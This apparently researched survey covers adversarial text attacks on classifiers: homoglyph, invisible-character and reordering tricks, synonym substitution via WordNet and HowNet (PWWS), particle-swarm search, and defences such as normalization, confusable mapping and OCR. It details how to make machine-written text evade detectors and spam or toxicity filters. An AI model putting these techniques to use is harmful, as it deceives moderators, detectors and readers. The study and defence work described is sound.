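In a word-based model, a Cyrillic letter turns the word into "unknown", just as a typo does. Models that read pieces of words use letter sequences that are common in a large collection of text. Words that mix two alphabets are rare there, so the dictionary has no piece with a Cyrillic letter between a Latin "d" and "l". The tokenizer might split the altered "delight" into "d", the Cyrillic letter and "light". If the model has a vector for the Cyrillic letter, it learned that vector mostly from Russian or similar text. Otherwise, the letter becomes "unknown".

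A zero-width space inside the word can split it in the same way, into "de", an unknown token and "light". A zero-width space between two words leaves both intact and only adds the unknown token. Some tokenizers can represent any character as bytes, so they never produce an unknown token, but they still replace a common token with an unusual series of tokens.

In an example from *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024), replacing 10% of a passage's characters changed 70% of its tokenization. Creo and Pudasaini also examined the vectors that ArguGPT, a detector of machine-written text, computes just before it assigns a label. For unaltered academic abstracts, the vectors for human and machine texts formed separate groups. After 10% of the characters were replaced, the vectors for both kinds of text fell into a third group, and the detector could no longer tell them apart.

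Boucher and colleagues found that invisible characters had no effect on three of the systems they attacked, including a toxic-comment classifier and a sentiment classifier. They suspect that these systems' tokenizers discard the characters, although the characters may also have appeared in the models' training data.

### VIPER

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) observed in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* that people easily read spellings such as "n00b" and "!d10t". Their attack, VIPER (for "visual perturber"), uses this by replacing each character in a text with probability p, choosing the replacement from up to 20 similar characters. It never queries the classifier, even to check whether the label has changed, so it defines a way to change text but has almost no search method.

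They compiled the similar characters in three ways:

- From images: they drew each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters on a grid of 24 by 24 points and compared the 576 brightness values. This sometimes turns one letter into another, such as "h" into "b".
- From names: every character has an official description. "Latin small letter a with grave" refers to the same letter as "Latin small letter a", so the two count as neighbours.
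- By hand: each of the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters gets one fixed version with an accent or similar mark, such as "ĉ" for "c".

They used the second and third lists for the attacks and kept the images for a defence.

With p = 0.1, VIPER changes about two of the 22 letters in "the film is a quiet delight" and has a 52% chance of altering at least one letter of "delight". With p = 0.4, that chance is 97%. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) reused VIPER at both settings, 0.1 for readability and 0.4 for a better chance of success.

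Six people tried to restore the original sentences from altered ones. Even with p = 0.8, they got at least 93% of the characters right with every list. With the hand-made list, they restored 75% of the sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% when they copied unaltered sentences, a difference that Eger and colleagues attribute to chance. The altered texts stay legible, but anybody can see the accents, so VIPER is one of the more visible attacks of this kind.

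The programs did far worse. With 40% of the characters altered, three systems that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60% of their normal score. The toxic-comment classifier declined least, losing 30% of its score only at p = 0.9. Eger and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because even a classifier that always picks the most common label scores 0.5 on the measure used for the toxic comments.

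For toxic comments, they also added up the model's probabilities for six categories, such as "insult" and "threat". With p = 0.1, this total fell for 24.1% of the toxic comments. Any fall counted as a success, even one too small to change a label, so the figure can't be compared with the attack success rates of other methods. In 55% of the successes, VIPER had altered one of 20 hand-picked offensive words. An attacker who targets such words could probably do better than one who changes letters at random, although the paper doesn't report how often VIPER altered one of these words in the failures.

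### Bad Characters

Boucher and colleagues removed the visible traces and added a search. They distinguish four classes of imperceptible change.

| Class | What the attacker stores | What the screen shows | What the model processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Zero-width characters in or between words | Nothing extra | Extra tokens, often a split word |
| Homoglyphs | A similar letter, often from another alphabet | The same or nearly the same letter | A rare or unknown token |
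| Reorderings | Characters in another order, with codes for text direction | The normal order | The stored order and the codes |
| Deletions | An extra character followed by a backspace | Nothing extra | The extra character and the backspace |

Unicode has control codes for documents that mix left-to-right text with right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic. An attacker can use them to make characters appear on screen in a different order from the one stored in the file. In one example, the screen showed "account 1234" but the file stored the digits as 4321, and a translation program produced a French sentence with the account number 4321.

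Boucher and colleagues chose the changes using differential evolution, which needs only the model's outputs. Each candidate is a list of numbers that specifies where and how to alter the text. The search starts with 32 random candidates. For each one, it picks three others, a, b and c, and replaces some of the candidate's numbers with a + F × (b − c), where F is a constant. The new candidate replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. After at most 10 rounds, or roughly 350 queries, the attacker uses the best candidate.

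They allowed up to five changes per text, where one change was a single invisible character, one homoglyph, one reordering or one deleted character.

| Victim model | Texts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's toxic-comment classifier | 250 | Performance down by up to 75% |
| RoBERTa (a successor of BERT) on sentence pairs | 100 | Chosen label in up to 80.0% of attempts |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) on emotions | 500 | Chosen label in up to 79.2% of attempts |

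The 80.0% success rate somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness. Boucher and colleagues targeted each of the three possible labels in turn, including the correct one, so about 33% of the attempts succeed with no change to the text. For the two wrong labels alone, the rate would be nearer 70%. The success rate was almost the same, at 79.6%, when the model returned only its label. A single change markedly reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on 500 sentence pairs.

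When Boucher and colleagues allowed 10 changes, their imperceptible attacks worked about as well against RoBERTa as TextBugger, DeepWordBug and three word-replacement attacks did. Their advantage is that the attacker can add more changes without altering the text's appearance, whereas a reader will notice ten typos. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same method against a system that checks claims against evidence. The search often altered names and main verbs, which matter most for matching evidence to a claim.

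These changes also have to reach the classifier intact. Most programs do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so a deletion attack usually requires sending the raw codes directly. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested the other three classes on real phones, with 10 messages for each type of change, recipient device and message service. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact on both Android and iPhone. The sending app corrupted the reordering codes as the message was being written, so Salman and colleagues left reorderings out of their main tests. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an attack that works on a text file may not work through an ordinary app.

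### Detectors of machine-written text

Many recent tests target classifiers that label a text as "human" or "machine". Some of these rely on perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict. For N tokens with probabilities p(t₁) to p(t_N), it is

exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(t_i))

Four tokens with a probability of 0.25 each have a perplexity of 4. If a homoglyph splits one of them into three tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, the perplexity rises to 20. Perplexity-based detectors treat unusually predictable text as machine-written, so the altered text appears more human.

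Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors of machine-written text on five sets of 2,000 texts, half of them human-written. They scored each detector by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the truth. The average score was 0.64 on the original texts, 0.17 after they replaced a random 5% of the characters with look-alikes, and −0.01 after they replaced every character that had a look-alike.

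Most detectors began to label nearly everything "human", but two, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, labelled nearly everything "machine" at high replacement rates. An average near zero therefore does not mean that all machine texts passed as human. Against those two detectors, an attacker who wants a machine text to pass as human would do worse by changing more characters. Creo and Pudasaini also altered the human texts, which an ordinary writer has no reason to do.

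In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a single RoBERTa detector on texts from M4, a collection of human and machine writing. Their test set had 5,000 English samples, but they do not state how many they attacked with homoglyphs.

| Characters replaced | Average number per text | Texts that evaded detection | Mean "machine" score |
|---|---|---|---|
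| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

In every row, the mean score nearly equals the share of texts still detected (for instance, 0.590 and 59% at a rate of 20%). This suggests that almost every text scores close to 0 or 1, so the homoglyphs change the classification of some texts and hardly affect the others. Creanga and Dinu attribute the evasion to rare or unknown tokens that the detector's training did not cover. RoBERTa's standard tokenizer works with bytes, so rare tokens are a more likely cause than unknown ones.

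They do not explain why the effect levels off. The detector is heavily biased towards the label "machine", which it also gave to 76.3% of formal human texts at its normal threshold. It may simply give many unreadable texts that label too.

The same detector withstood other attacks much better. Only 5% of machine texts evaded it after a language model had rewritten them three times to sound more human. A greedy search for replacement words found no useful change in 49 of 50 texts. The homoglyph results don't hold for all RoBERTa-based detectors. In Creo and Pudasaini's tests, ArguGPT could not separate human from machine texts at all when homoglyphs replaced only 5% of the characters.

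### How software finds and removes the characters

A person looking at the screen can't detect these attacks, but a program can look up the alphabet of every character and flag a word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, or an English word with a zero-width space inside. Creanga and Dinu accept that homoglyphs are easy to find this way and claim only that detectors without such a check miss them. The check misses words written entirely in Cyrillic letters, such as "рау", which looks like "pay". It also flags innocent mixtures, such as Latin brand names to which Russian writers have attached Cyrillic endings.

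A defense can clean the text before it reaches the classifier instead of flagging it. The standard tool is Unicode normalization, which converts different encodings of the same character into one form. One variant, NFKC, turns the wide "ｅ" of East Asian typesetting into an ordinary "e" and splits the joined "ﬁ" into two letters. It leaves accents and zero-width spaces in place, and it does not convert letters between alphabets, because a Cyrillic letter is a different character from the Latin one it resembles. In Creanga and Dinu's test, 41% of the texts evaded the detector both before and after NFKC.

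Confusable-character mapping uses a table to replace letters from other alphabets with their Latin counterparts. This mapping reduced the share of texts that evaded detection from 41% to 2%. The result depends on whether the table contains the characters the attacker uses. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of confusable characters, but Boucher and colleagues consider a complete mapping a daunting task given the size of Unicode. *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026) cites earlier research that found no tool able to convert every homoglyph automatically, so people had to convert the rest by hand.

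Eger and colleagues tested a related method, which replaces each non-standard character with the standard one whose image is most similar. It restored performance almost completely against the fixed accents from the hand-made list, but worked less well against the more varied characters chosen by name. It also slightly reduced performance on unaltered English, which contains some foreign words and names.

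Mapping look-alikes to Latin letters does more damage in other languages. A simple mapping would turn the Russian word "сон" ("dream") into a Latin "c", a Latin "o" and a Cyrillic "н", creating the mix of alphabets it was meant to remove. A filter can limit the damage by applying the mapping only to text it classifies as English, but then it needs a reliable way to recognize the language.

Deleting all zero-width characters stops these attacks but has a similar drawback. Persian spelling uses one zero-width character to separate parts of a word, and some emoji use another to join several symbols. Dilworth, who studies how writers can hide their identity, points out that platforms with users in many languages have good reasons to keep such characters. Where a service can't delete them, Boucher and colleagues recommend adding them to the model's dictionary so that they no longer become "unknown".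 For attacks that reorder characters, they suggest rearranging the stored characters into the order shown on screen.

The most general remedy is to draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the classifier receives only what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tested this on 500 altered sentences per class, with a translation model as the target. OCR stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. However, it also misread some ordinary text, which lowered the translation score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, and it adds computing time for every message. OCR would not remove accents like those added by VIPER, because they are visible in the image and an accurate system would reproduce them.

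Training the model on altered texts avoids the damage that cleaning does to legitimate writing, but it protects mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. Salman and colleagues trained spam filters on some types of attack and tested them on others. The protection carried over almost completely to similar changes, such as from one kind of typo to another, but much less to homoglyphs.

Salman and colleagues got better results by combining several models with different tokenizers, because a text that breaks one tokenizer may not affect another. Their most robust rule marked a message as spam if at least one model did. This rule also blocks more genuine messages, so they recommend a strict setting where most messages are advertising and a more lenient one for bank notices and login codes.

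## Substitute words from WordNet and HowNet

Spelling checkers and Unicode filters don't catch attacks that replace one correctly spelled word with another. The difficulty is finding substitutes that a reader will accept, and attackers can look for them in WordNet and HowNet.

### How the two resources are organised

Princeton University hosts WordNet, whose basic unit is the synonym set, or synset, a group of words that share one meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. For example, "delight" is in one synset with "joy" and "pleasure", meaning something that makes people happy, and in another with "delectation", meaning the feeling itself. *Neurocognitive Informatics Manifesto* (2021) lists other relations that WordNet records: antonymy (opposites), hypernymy and hyponymy (more general and more specific terms, such as "food" and "pie") and meronymy (parts of a whole).

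HowNet's minimal units of meaning are called sememes. According to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), HowNet's compilers analysed the meanings of thousands of Chinese characters, then merged and filtered the results into a list of 2,187 sememes. The entry for "apple" has four senses (computer, phone, fruit and tree), each the root of a small tree of sememes. *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* (2018) gives the example of the Chinese word for "ironsmith", whose only sense is "human", modified by "occupation", "metal" and "industrial".

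*Sememe Prediction* (2018) notes that a sense has at most eight sememes. Many words in HowNet share a description, even though eight sememes allow enough combinations to give each of its roughly 100,000 words its own. This is because the sememes often indicate little more than what kind of thing a word refers to. The attack relies on these shared descriptions.

### The rules for replacing a word

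With WordNet, an attacker may replace a word with any other member of one of its synsets. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) ignores hypernyms and hyponyms because they can lead to unnatural replacements, such as "rank" for "fifth". It also filters synonyms by part of speech, because "exploitation" can replace the noun "use" and "practice" the verb, but using either in the other's place produces nonsense. The filter looks up all the synonyms of a word and keeps those with the most frequent part of speech. This is crude, since it keeps the same synonyms whether "use" is a noun or a verb in the sentence.

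Zang and colleagues set a stricter condition for HowNet. One word can replace another only if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. The attack changes only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs).

Inflected words need two further steps. A dictionary lists "scream" but not "screams", so the program reduces the word to its base form (lemmatization) before looking up a substitute such as "yell"; otherwise it would miss many candidates. It then restores the ending to get "yells", which avoids errors such as "she yell".

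Other attacks apply HowNet more loosely. *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a substitute share one sememe with the original word. Taken literally, that rule would allow "surgeon" or "thief" in place of "ironsmith", because all three words share the sememe "human". A "HowNet substitute" can therefore be anything from a near-synonym to a distantly related word, depending on the paper.

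### Word vectors and language models as sources

An attacker who chooses substitutes by their word vectors may pick an antonym, because the vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in similar contexts. Yang and colleagues list "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly" as the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. Attackers can correct for this with counter-fitting, which moves known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart.

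A masked language model such as BERT fills in a blank with words that fit the grammar and the context, but for "the food was ___" it may score "good" and "bad" equally. Swapping one for the other in a restaurant review reverses the true label.

Both sources can supply as many candidates as the attacker wants, but their quality suffers. Zang and colleagues tested an attack that limits the distance between word vectors and requires a minimum language-model score. When they relaxed these limits to fool the classifier more often, the share of successful attacks that kept their original label fell from 65.5% to 59.5% against a BiLSTM and from 74.5% to 56.5% against BERT.

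A knowledge base avoids most antonyms but often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) points out that WordNet's synonym sets do not depend on context. In one example from 2019, random WordNet synonyms turned "a small love story" into "a belittled honey taradiddle". "Honey" is a synonym of "love" only as a form of address, and "taradiddle" of "story" only in the sense of a lie. A filter based on word frequency can also easily spot such rare words.

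A language model can remove candidates that don't fit the sentence, but this leaves few. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) found that such a filter in a genetic-algorithm attack removed 65% of the candidates on average.

### PWWS: choosing synonyms and their order

The best-known WordNet attack is probability weighted word saliency, or PWWS. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, designed it as a soft-label black-box attack. It works in four steps:

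1. For each word, try all its synonyms in the original text, one at a time, and keep the one that lowers the probability of the true label most. This loss is ΔPᵢ for word i.
2. Replace each word with "unknown" and record how far the probability falls. This is the word's saliency, Sᵢ.
3. Give each word the score Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ × exp(Sᵢ) / (exp(S₁) + … + exp(Sₙ)), where n is the number of words. The fraction is a softmax over the saliencies.
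4. Starting with the highest score, put in the chosen synonyms one after another until the label changes.

In an example with invented figures, the model gives "the film is a quiet delight" a probability of 0.88 for "positive". The saliency is 0.01 for "is" and zero for "the" and "a", and the attacker does not replace these three words.

| Word | Saliency S | Softmax weight | Best synonym | Loss ΔP | Score H |
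|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.02 | 0.154 | picture | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| quiet | 0.10 | 0.167 | restrained | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| delight | 0.40 | 0.225 | pleasure | 0.24 | 0.054 |

Substituting "restrained" lowers the probability of "positive" more than substituting "pleasure" does, but "delight" has the higher score because the model depends on it more. The attacker therefore replaces "delight" with "pleasure" first, which lowers the probability to 0.64. The label is still "positive", so the attacker also substitutes "restrained". If the two substitutions together lower the probability to 0.38, the attack ends with "the film is a restrained pleasure", labelled "negative".

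The denominator is the same for every word, so the order depends only on exp(Sᵢ) × ΔPᵢ. A word with a saliency of 0.40 gets only 1.49 times the weight of a word with zero saliency, so saliency mostly affects the order of words with similar ΔPᵢ.

PWWS also fixes the synonyms and the order of replacement in advance, using tests on the original text. If the first replacement makes a different synonym the best choice for the next word, the attack still uses the one chosen earlier.

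#### Names and numbers

WordNet has few synonyms for names, so Ren and colleagues added a separate rule for named entities such as people, places and organisations. The program looks for entities of the same type as the original that never appear in texts with the true label, and adds the most frequent one to the word's candidates. For example, the candidate added for a place is another place that appears only in texts with other labels.

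This rule can change what a text states. In one of the paper's examples, the attack changes a film rating from "1/10" to "7", and the model relabels the negative review as positive with 90% confidence. The replacement probably comes from the entity rule, since "7" is not a synonym of "1/10". A reader would probably still label the review negative, because the rest of it is plainly negative.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, PWWS attacked a favourable review by replacing parts of people's names with "BAD", so that the musician Nusrat Fateh Ali Khan became "BAD BAD Ali Khan". This probably happened because the program had misclassified a capitalised "BAD" in other reviews as a name. A model that scores a review lower because it contains "BAD" three times isn't making an obvious mistake.

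The version of PWWS in the TextAttack library omits the entity rule because that rule requires the whole dataset and its correct labels in advance. It also adds a ban on replacing very common words. TextAttack results for "PWWS" therefore come from a somewhat different attack than the one in the 2019 paper.

#### Results

Ren and colleagues attacked six combinations of dataset and model, using 2,000 altered texts for each attack method. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

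| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | After random synonyms | After PWWS | Words PWWS replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-based CNN | 86.55% | 45.36% | 5.50% | 3.81% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.86% | 37.79% | 2.00% | 3.38% |
| AG News, character-based CNN | 89.70% | 67.80% | 56.30% | 18.93% |
| AG News, word-based CNN | 90.56% | 74.13% | 56.72% | 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 74.50% | 53.00% | 35.10% |
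| Yahoo! Answers, word-based CNN | 96.01% | 82.09% | 57.71% | 25.43% |

The attack sharply reduced the classifiers' accuracy on film reviews while changing fewer than 4% of the words. It was much less effective when the task was to classify news by topic, even though it replaced between a sixth and a third of the text. One reason may be that many words in a news item indicate its topic, and a synonym, such as "atomic" for "nuclear", usually indicates the same topic.

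Most of the gain on IMDB came from picking the most damaging synonym for each word. When the attacker did this but replaced words in the order they appeared, the CNN's accuracy still fell to 10.00%. Using the PWWS order lowered accuracy slightly further and cut the share of replaced words from 15.06% to 3.81%. For the BiLSTM, that share fell much less, from 4.34% to 3.38%.

The two papers' results on Yahoo! Answers are hard to compare because Yang and colleagues measured an accuracy of only about 71% for similar models on unaltered texts.

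People were less easily misled than the models. Crowd workers gave the right label to 98% of the original IMDB reviews and 93% of those altered to fool the CNN. But some of the published examples are doubtful. In one, "this movie was funny as hell" becomes "this movie was laughable as hell", and the label changes from positive to negative. WordNet lists the two adjectives as synonyms, but many readers would take the second as an insult.

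### How many candidates each source offers

Synonyms soon run out. Zang and colleagues counted the average number of substitutes that three sources offered for a word.

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors with a language-model filter | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| HowNet | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

HowNet offered about four times as many candidates per word as WordNet, and the gap in possible sentences grows with each replaceable word. A sentence with eight replaceable words has 65,535 altered versions with three candidates per word and about 430 million with eleven. The larger set contains more versions that fool the classifier, which helps to explain why HowNet had a higher success rate than WordNet in all the tests with greedy search and with a particle swarm. Finding those versions in the larger set also requires a better search.

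The paper's example of where the extra candidates come from is an SST-2 sentence: "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped." WordNet has no synonym for "pie". The word vectors and language model produce "tart", "pizza", "apple", "cake", "cheesecake" and the seemingly unrelated "shoemaker". HowNet supplies 63 words, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "cream" and "chocolate".

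Zang and colleagues consider many of the HowNet words appropriate. The words all refer to food, but ham is not a kind of pie, and the swap even changes the meaning of the next word, "dish". A pie dish is a container, while a ham dish is more likely to be a meal.

### What "the same meaning" requires

Whether "ham" is an acceptable substitute depends on the classifier's task. A sentiment label depends on the writer's judgement of the film, which is the same whether the character breaks a pie dish or a ham dish. The loose relation in HowNet therefore does little harm here, while an apparently closer synonym such as "laughable" can reverse the judgement.

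Human judgements on SST-2 fit this view. People gave the expected label to 90.0% of the unaltered sentences. For sentences altered by the HowNet attack, the figure was 70.5% when the target was the BiLSTM and 72.0% when it was BERT. For the attack that combined WordNet with greedy search, the figures were 72.0% and 66.5%. The differences between the two attacks were not statistically significant, but the figures for both were clearly lower than for the unaltered sentences, so a dictionary entry does not guarantee a valid substitute, even for sentiment.

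For topic classification, a substitute has to belong to the same subject area. "Ham" for "pie" would pass in an article about cooking. Yang and colleagues violated this requirement when they replaced "baseball" with "cubicle" in the question "How do I become a baseball player?", and they counted the new label as a success. The only remaining hint of sport is "player", which could equally refer to music or games, so it's hard to say what the correct topic is.

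Inference tasks such as SNLI are the most demanding, because the label depends on the facts in the sentences. If the first sentence says that a woman bakes a pie in her kitchen, it follows that she bakes a pie, but replacing "pie" with "ham" in the second sentence makes the inference fail. A model that changes its answer after this swap is correct, so the attack is invalid.

A true synonym is safe here, but a more general word in the second sentence can also preserve the label "follows". For example, "The woman bakes some food" still follows from the first sentence. When the second sentence contradicts the first, a more specific word usually preserves the contradiction. WordNet records which words are more general or more specific than others, although attacks generally use only its synonym sets.

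Zang and colleagues ran their attack on SNLI but asked people to judge only SST-2 sentences. Their measurement of validity for HowNet therefore does not cover its substitutes on SNLI, where a change from "pie" to "ham" matters most.

### Chinese and other languages

An attack built on WordNet needs a comparable resource in the language of the text. Wang and colleagues say WordNet covers more than 200 languages, but the coverage is very uneven. In their experiments, it provided an average of 2.38 candidates per token in English and 0.27 in Chinese, so most Chinese tokens had none. They attribute the low Chinese figure to the limited amount of hand-compiled material. Another likely reason is that Chinese BERT reads single characters, while many dictionary entries are longer.

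The shortage made attacks much less successful. Attacks with access to the model's parameters fooled a Chinese BERT classifier on 15.6% of news headlines using WordNet alone, compared with 95.0% using substitutes generated by BERT.

HowNet is a more natural choice for Chinese. Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, adapted the usual English attack, a greedy search with word importance ranking. They first split the text into words with a program, since written Chinese has no spaces. For each original word, they then took the five words with the most similar sememes and compared these substitutes with suggestions from a masked language model.

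On shopping reviews, HowNet substitutes fooled the classifier in 81.2% of attacks, compared with 53.7% for the language model's suggestions. When a sentence encoder had to score the similarity of the original and altered texts at 0.9 or higher, the rates fell to 56.5% and 48.0%. On news topics, the two sources hardly differed.

Four volunteers rated 30 altered reviews from each attack on a scale from 1 to 5. The HowNet texts received 2.94 for keeping the original label and 2.69 for fluency, the lowest scores of all the attacks. The language model's texts scored 3.41 and 3.70. An attack that replaced characters with others that sound the same scored highest, at 4.44 and 4.31, because Chinese readers are used to this kind of typing error.

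Liu and colleagues suggest that successful replacements are often distant synonyms because most models still classify a text correctly when a common synonym is used. This explanation applies to other languages too. If an attacker tries five candidates, the four good ones may leave the label unchanged, so the poor one appears in the published example. In one review, replacing "terrible" with "mediocre" in a description of a screen's colour changed the model's label from negative to positive. In a news item about the death of an animation director, the attack replaced the word for "director" with one for the leading player in an orchestra.

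Researchers have tried to extend HowNet to other languages automatically. *Towards Building a Multilingual Sememe Knowledge Base* (2019) predicts sememes for the synonym sets of BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so that one description can serve words in many languages. Liu and colleagues expect their procedure to apply to other languages, but they are unsure whether it would both succeed often and produce fluent text.

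### Combining sources

The two knowledge bases complement each other, since WordNet's synonyms are closer in meaning and HowNet covers more words. Using the same search method throughout, Yang and colleagues found that adding HowNet to WordNet raised the success rate against a CNN on Yahoo! Answers from 70.3% to 90.1% and reduced the average number of replacements from 2.78 to 1.85. They measured only these two things, so the gain may include many swaps like "cubicle" for "baseball".

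They also looked up pairs of words as phrases. Replacing each word separately can turn "New York" into "Fresh York" and "high school" into "tall school". If WordNet has a synonym for the whole phrase, the attack uses that instead, such as "secondary school" for "high school" and "Olympiad" for "Olympic Games". This lowered the success rate slightly, to 88.6% in the Yahoo! Answers test, but produced more sensible phrases.

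*SemAttack* combines WordNet with misspellings and with words that BERT places close to the original. To find these neighbours, Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of about 22,000 English words and stored BERT's vector for the word in each sentence. For a word under attack, the method finds the 700 stored vectors nearest to that word's vector and keeps the words that occur more than eight times among them. Because the vector depends on the sentence, "experienced" leads to "skilled" in "experienced sales rep" and to "encountered" in "what I've experienced here". WordNet and HowNet can't make that distinction without an additional program.

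On restaurant and shop reviews, substitutes from WordNet alone fooled BERT on 84.6% of texts, BERT neighbours on 91.3%, and all three sources together on 97.6%. The ranking changed when Wang and colleagues tried SNLI texts built against BERT on a much larger model, DeBERTa, without querying it. The WordNet texts fooled DeBERTa in 86.8% of cases and those with BERT neighbours in 80.6%. On SNLI, however, WordNet substitutes had fooled BERT itself far less often.

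### Lexical resources after the arrival of language models

Language models now supply some of the substitute words, but dictionaries such as WordNet and HowNet are still used. The models' clearest advantage is coverage, since they can suggest substitutes for names, new expressions and words in languages without a large lexical database. They also take context into account.

*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still uses WordNet much as PWWS did. The attack applies LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision, then replaces the most influential words with WordNet synonyms. It starts with one word and adds more until the label changes. Some replacements change only a capital letter, such as "average" for "Average".

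The lists are also useful for comparing search methods, because anyone can reproduce the same candidates. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* tested its search on the WordNet candidates from PWWS and the HowNet candidates from Zang and colleagues, so that the methods in each comparison searched the same possible texts. Such comparisons are harder to repeat with a language model, because its suggestions change with the model and its settings.

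## Particle swarm search for a working combination

Once the attacker has a list of substitutes for each word, they must choose which ones to use together. A sentence with eight replaceable words and eleven substitutes for each has roughly 430 million versions, or about 1.1 million if the attacker may change no more than four words. Zang and colleagues therefore treat word replacement as a combinatorial optimisation problem, in which a program looks for a good combination without testing all of them.

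### Where greedy search gets stuck

Greedy search changes one word at a time and never undoes a change, so it can miss substitutes that work only in combination. In this invented example, the attacker has two substitutes each for "quiet" and "delight" in "the film is a quiet delight". The table gives the probability of "positive" for every combination.

| | delight | pleasure | joy |
|---|---|---|---|
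| quiet | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| silent | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| hushed | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The best single change is "hushed", which lowers the probability to 0.55. Adding "pleasure" then lowers it to 0.52, and the attack fails because no words are left to change. "Silent pleasure" would have worked, but greedy search ruled out "silent" by choosing "hushed" in the first round. Beam search that keeps two texts would find it, because it also keeps "quiet pleasure" after the first round and replaces "quiet" with "silent" in the next.

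A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered sentences. In each round, the program replaces a word in every sentence, scores the results and carries the best one over unchanged. It fills the other places with children of two parents, choosing high-scoring parents more often. Each word of a child comes from either parent at random. A child of "the film is a silent delight" and "the film is a quiet pleasure" has a one-in-four chance of being "the film is a silent pleasure".

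Zang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Open the Boxes of Words*, an early version of their swarm paper, used a genetic algorithm with HowNet substitutes. They changed the score that decides which sentences become parents to

f = (c − c₀) / m

where c is the probability of the target label for the altered sentence, c₀ is the same probability for the original, and m is the share of words changed. A sentence that raises the probability of "negative" from 0.12 to 0.36 with one change in six words scores 1.44. One that reaches 0.48 with three changes scores only 0.72, so it is half as likely to become a parent.

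This attack fooled an LSTM on 76.5% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 58.5% for WordNet substitutes and 57.0% for neighbours in an embedding space. On Chinese reviews from the site Dianping, its success rate was 93.1%, compared with 86.5% for a Chinese thesaurus. The paper does not report how much the new score contributed by itself.

### Ordinary particle swarm optimisation

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995 for problems whose solutions are lists of numbers. The program keeps many candidate solutions, called particles. Each particle has a position x, a velocity v and a record of the best position p that it has reached so far. All particles also share g, the best position that any of them has reached. In each round, the program updates every dimension d of every particle:

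v_d ← ω v_d + c₁r₁(p_d − x_d) + c₂r₂(g_d − x_d)

x_d ← x_d + v_d

The inertia ω sets how much of its old velocity a particle keeps. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how strongly the two best positions pull it, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn again at each update.

Suppose a particle is at 2 with a velocity of 1, its own best position is 5 and the swarm's best is 8. If ω is 0.8 and both pulls happen to have a strength of 0.5, the new velocity is 0.8 + 1.5 + 3.0 = 5.3, and the particle moves to 7.3. Particles often overshoot and swing back, so the program also tests points around the best positions. Unlike the sentences in a genetic algorithm, which are replaced by their offspring, a particle stays in the search throughout and keeps a record of its own best position.

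### A swarm of sentences

The formula for numbers does not work on words, because subtraction is not defined for them. Zang and colleagues built on a version for binary variables that Kennedy and Eberhart published in 1997. A position is a whole sentence, with one dimension per word, and each dimension can hold the original word or one of its substitutes. The score of a position is the victim model's probability for the target label. The velocity is still one number per word, but it now determines the probability that the word changes.

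The search runs as follows:

1. Make 60 copies of the original sentence, replace one word in each, and give every word a random velocity.
2. Score all the sentences, and record each particle's best position and the swarm's best. If any sentence gets the target label, the attack has succeeded.
3. Update the velocities.
4. Move particles towards their own best positions, then towards the swarm's best.
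5. Mutate some of the sentences by replacing one more word, and return to step 2. After 20 rounds without success, give up.

The attacker needs soft-label access, because without probabilities there would be no best position to follow.

The new formula for the velocity is

v_d ← ω v_d + (1 − ω) × [I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

where I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−v_d)), turns the velocity into a probability between 0 and 1.

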